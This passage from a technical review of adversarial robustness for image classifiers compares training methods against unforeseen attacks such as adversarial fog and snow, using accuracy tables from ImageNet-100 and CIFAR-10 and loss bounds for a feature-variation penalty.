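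A defence that relies on the slope of the loss near the training size works only against attacks of similar size. Fog that brightens every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 has an L2 norm of about 5.5, several times the usual training limits, and the slope near the training size does little to predict the loss at that size.

### Results on held-out fog and snow

Azizmalayeri and Rohban tested this directly on ImageNet-100 with a ResNet-34. They adjusted the size of each training attack so that clean accuracy was similar for all the methods. No model trained on fog, snow, Gabor noise or elastic warping. "Six attacks" is the mean over these four, spatial warping and recolouring, calculated from the published figures, and the last column adds random noise and blur, which no attacker optimises:

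| Training | Clean | Fog | Snow | Gabor | Elastic | Six attacks | With random noise and blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 70.1% | 17.5% | 34.7% | 50.6% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 33.4% |
| L-infinity | 70.3% | 13.0% | 45.4% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 34.5% | 34.2% |
| JPEG | 72.4% | 14.5% | 36.4% | 54.6% | 44.4% | 32.7% | 36.6% |
| PAT | 70.1% | 16.2% | 39.4% | 52.9% | 46.9% | 37.0% | 37.3% |
| Lagrangian | 70.0% | 17.2% | 42.8% | 54.2% | 47.9% | 38.6% | 40.5% |

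The Lagrangian method has the best average, but its lead over PAT shrinks from 3.2 points to 1.6 when the random noise and blur are excluded. Neither method is the best choice for weather, because L2 training is slightly better on fog, L-infinity training is better on snow, and both are simpler. The broader methods gain mostly on spatial warping, where PAT and the Lagrangian method reach about 35%, compared with about 15% for the norm-trained models.

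All five models do badly against fog. The fog size is 256, the second of the six sizes in the 2019 calibration. At that size, the best fog specialist kept 83.8% accuracy, 66 points more than the best model in the table. For snow, also at its second size, the specialist kept 81.1%, 36 points more than the best model. The specialists used a larger network and faced the weaker 2019 attacks, which aimed at a random wrong label, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 66-point gap.

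### Penalising features that move under attack

A trainer can also keep a norm-bounded or perceptual attack and add a second goal, which is to make the network's features change as little as possible when the image changes. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call the average size of this movement variation. For features h and an allowed set N, it is

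$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2\right]$$

Suppose S is the set used in training, for example L-infinity noise, and T is a larger set that contains it, for example the union of that noise and fog. With R for the expected loss under the worst attack, they prove that

$$R_T - R_S \le \rho\,\sigma\, V(h, T)$$

ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the network's output, and σ limits how fast the output can change with the features. In most of their experiments, h is the network's final scores, so σ is 1, and for the usual loss ρ is √2. If fog and noise together moved the scores by at most 0.5 on average, adding fog could raise the loss by at most 0.71. If they moved the scores by 5, the bound would be 7.1, which is too large to be useful because guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3.

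The trainer cannot measure V(h, T) without knowing the future attack. The method therefore relies on a second assumption, that variation under T is at most some increasing function of variation under S. Reducing variation under S, which the trainer can measure, then lowers the upper limit on variation under T.

Dai and colleagues prove that such a function exists for linear features and norm-bounded attacks. The linear case also suggests what would happen with fog. If S is L2 noise of size 0.5 and T adds fog that brightens a whole CIFAR-10 image evenly by up to 0.1, two images in T can be at most about 6.0 apart, while two images in S can be 1.0 apart. For linear features, variation under T is therefore at most about six times the largest variation under S. The guarantee still holds but is looser, and adversarial fog that varies across the picture would loosen it further.

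No such proof exists for deep networks. In measurements on 315 saved models for each training norm, the relation between norm-bounded sets was roughly proportional, with a fairly small slope. According to the 2022 paper, its bounds can be loose and may predict the loss under new attacks poorly.

### What the penalty gains and what it takes

The training objective adds the variation to the usual loss:

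$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) + \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x)} \|h(x') - h(x'')\|_2\right]$$

Finding the second maximum takes a separate attack, which moves two copies of the image apart in feature space. If both attacks take ten steps, a batch needs 33 gradients instead of 11, as many as the average scheme needs for three families.

These are the CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18. The fourth column counts images that the model classifies correctly under both the trained family and spatial warping, and the union also includes recolouring and larger L2 and L-infinity attacks:

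| Training | Clean | Trained family | With spatial warping | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| L-infinity with penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| L2 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| L2 with penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

The penalty raises union accuracy by 10 to 11 points without lowering accuracy on the trained family. Clean accuracy falls by 3 points with L2 training and by 10 with L-infinity training. A network that gave every image the same features would have no variation but could not classify anything, so a strong enough penalty must reduce accuracy.

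The combination with PAT looks better. With a perceptual limit of 0.5, adding the penalty raised union accuracy over L-infinity, L2, spatial and recolouring attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%, and clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. The max scheme in the PAT comparison, with the same architecture and the same four families, had 84.0% clean accuracy and 21.4% union accuracy. PAT with the penalty was more accurate on both measures without training on any of the four families.

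The result depends heavily on λ, though. With λ halved, union accuracy was 3.7%. A developer who cannot test on the new attacks would have no direct way to find the better value. With a perceptual limit of 1, the penalty raised union accuracy only from 27.8% to 28.8%.

Kang and colleagues also found a gain on their broader test, where adding the penalty to PAT raised UA2 on 100 ImageNet classes from 26.2% to 29.5%. Because UA2 is an average across attacks, it could rise by 3.3 points without any change in accuracy under snow.

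### Mixing images during norm training

PixMix alters the training images without attacking them. It blends photographs with intricate pictures such as fractals, which takes no gradients. Kang and colleagues combined it with L-infinity adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix alone | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| L-infinity, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
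| L-infinity, 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| L-infinity, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |

PixMix improved both clean accuracy and UA2, which adversarial training alone rarely does. Training at 4/255 with PixMix beats training at 8/255 without it by 3.7 points on UA2 and 7.1 points on clean images. At 8/255, PixMix also raises the share of clean accuracy that the model keeps under attack from 49% to 54%, so better classification in general explains only part of the UA2 gain.

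MNG-AC, which trains on three norms, has a higher UA2 of 51.1%, but differences in training images may explain this. PixMix adds no attack steps and could also be used in a union scheme.

Several of the eight UA2 attacks overlay patterns such as wood grain, polygons and Gabor stripes on the picture. PixMix may help partly because it trains the network on similar pictures. That would still be useful, but it would make these attacks less novel, and the gain could be smaller on an attack like elastic warping.

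Mixing images cannot replace training on attacks. CutMix, which pastes part of one training photograph into another, gave a ResNet-50 slightly higher clean accuracy on ImageNet than ordinary training did. Under adversarial snow, however, the CutMix model was 3.0% accurate, compared with 15.6% for a model trained against L-infinity attacks.

### Adding attacks after deployment

A trainer can wait until a new attack appears and then fine-tune the model on it, as in Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues' 2025 paper on continual robust training. Starting from a robust model keeps each update short, and the trainer doesn't need to guess in advance which attack families will matter.

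The difficulty is forgetting, which probably caused much of the drop in noise accuracy in the CAS experiment that fine-tuned one model on eleven attack families in turn. Continual robust training counters forgetting with a penalty on the network's output scores (logits).

The bound from variation regularisation suggests why this can work. Let z be the scores, and suppose that the old attack moves them by at most r₁ from their values on the clean image and the new attack by at most r₂. For the usual loss,

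$$|L_{\text{old}} - L_{\text{new}}| \le \sqrt{2}\,(r_1 + r_2)$$

If both distances are 0.2, the losses under the two attacks differ by at most 0.57. So if fine-tuning lowers the loss on the new attack and keeps both distances small, the loss on the old attack cannot be much higher than the loss on the new one. For fog, the trainer would have to keep r₂ small even though fog changes the pixels a lot.

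Talluri reports that the experiments cover more than 100 combinations of attacks and that the method retains more robustness to earlier attacks. He adds that the attacks come from a fixed list and that the method guarantees nothing against other types. The model stays exposed to a new attack until someone notices it, writes a program that reproduces it and finishes updating the model. Writing the program could be the slowest step for weather-like attacks, because the program has to be differentiable.

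### One network that adapts to the attack size

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, address a narrower problem, a single attack family whose size varies. Their network receives the expected size ε as an extra input. A small added network turns ε into a scale Γ and a shift B, which adjust the inner features F(x):

$$\big(1 + \Gamma(\epsilon)\big) \odot F(x) + B(\epsilon)$$

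Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Most weights are shared across all sizes, and the addition makes the network only 4.6% larger. Training draws a new size at random for each attack.

On CIFAR-10 with L-infinity noise, one ResNet-18 of this kind had 93.9% accuracy on clean images and 45.2% at 8/255. Two separate models, one trained on clean images and one trained at 8/255, had 95.1% and 43.1% respectively. On Tiny-ImageNet with a wider network, the method reached only 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for a model trained specifically for that noise size.

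The results cover only L-infinity noise. To handle fog and noise together, the extra input would have to describe the attack's family as well as its size, and the model would need this input for each image. A detector could supply it, but an attacker might fool the detector, as they might fool the gate in a mixture of experts.

### Where union training still does better

Training on listed attacks is still more effective against the listed families, especially norm-bounded ones. In the CIFAR-10 comparison with PAT, the average scheme was more accurate than the better PAT model by nearly 10 points under L-infinity noise, about 5 points under L2 noise and 4 points on clean images. Its accuracy against the union of attacks was lower because it was weaker against spatial warping.

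Azizmalayeri and Rohban compared their method with multi steepest descent, which trains on the union of three norms, at a clean accuracy of about 80.5% for both:

| CIFAR-10 attack | Multi steepest descent | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 48.7% | 48.1% |
| L2, 1.0 | 49.1% | 54.2% |
| At most ten pixels | 70.2% | 63.4% |
| Spatial warping | 14.9% | 41.6% |
| Recolouring | 55.3% | 69.1% |

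The union model leads most clearly against changes to a few pixels, which resemble the L1 attacks it was trained on. The Lagrangian model is far ahead on the two attack families least like norm-bounded noise.

The case for including the attack in training is much stronger for adversarial fog. No method trained without fog exceeded 17.5% accuracy on ImageNet-100, at an attack size where a fog specialist can keep more than 80%. A union model would probably fall short of that specialist, but it would have to score more than 60 points lower to do as badly as the methods trained without fog. Azizmalayeri and Rohban left union training out of their ImageNet-100 test, partly because they wanted every test attack to be new and partly because PAT had already beaten the union schemes on other families. That earlier comparison didn't include fog, so it gives no reason to expect PAT to beat a model trained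 on fog.

A trainer can combine the two approaches. CAS already includes a perceptual attack among its 21 families, and an alternating scheme could use the perceptual attack on some batches and fog on others for about the same compute as either alone. The perceptual attack would cover many faint changes that nobody listed, and fog the large visible changes that the perceptual limit excludes.
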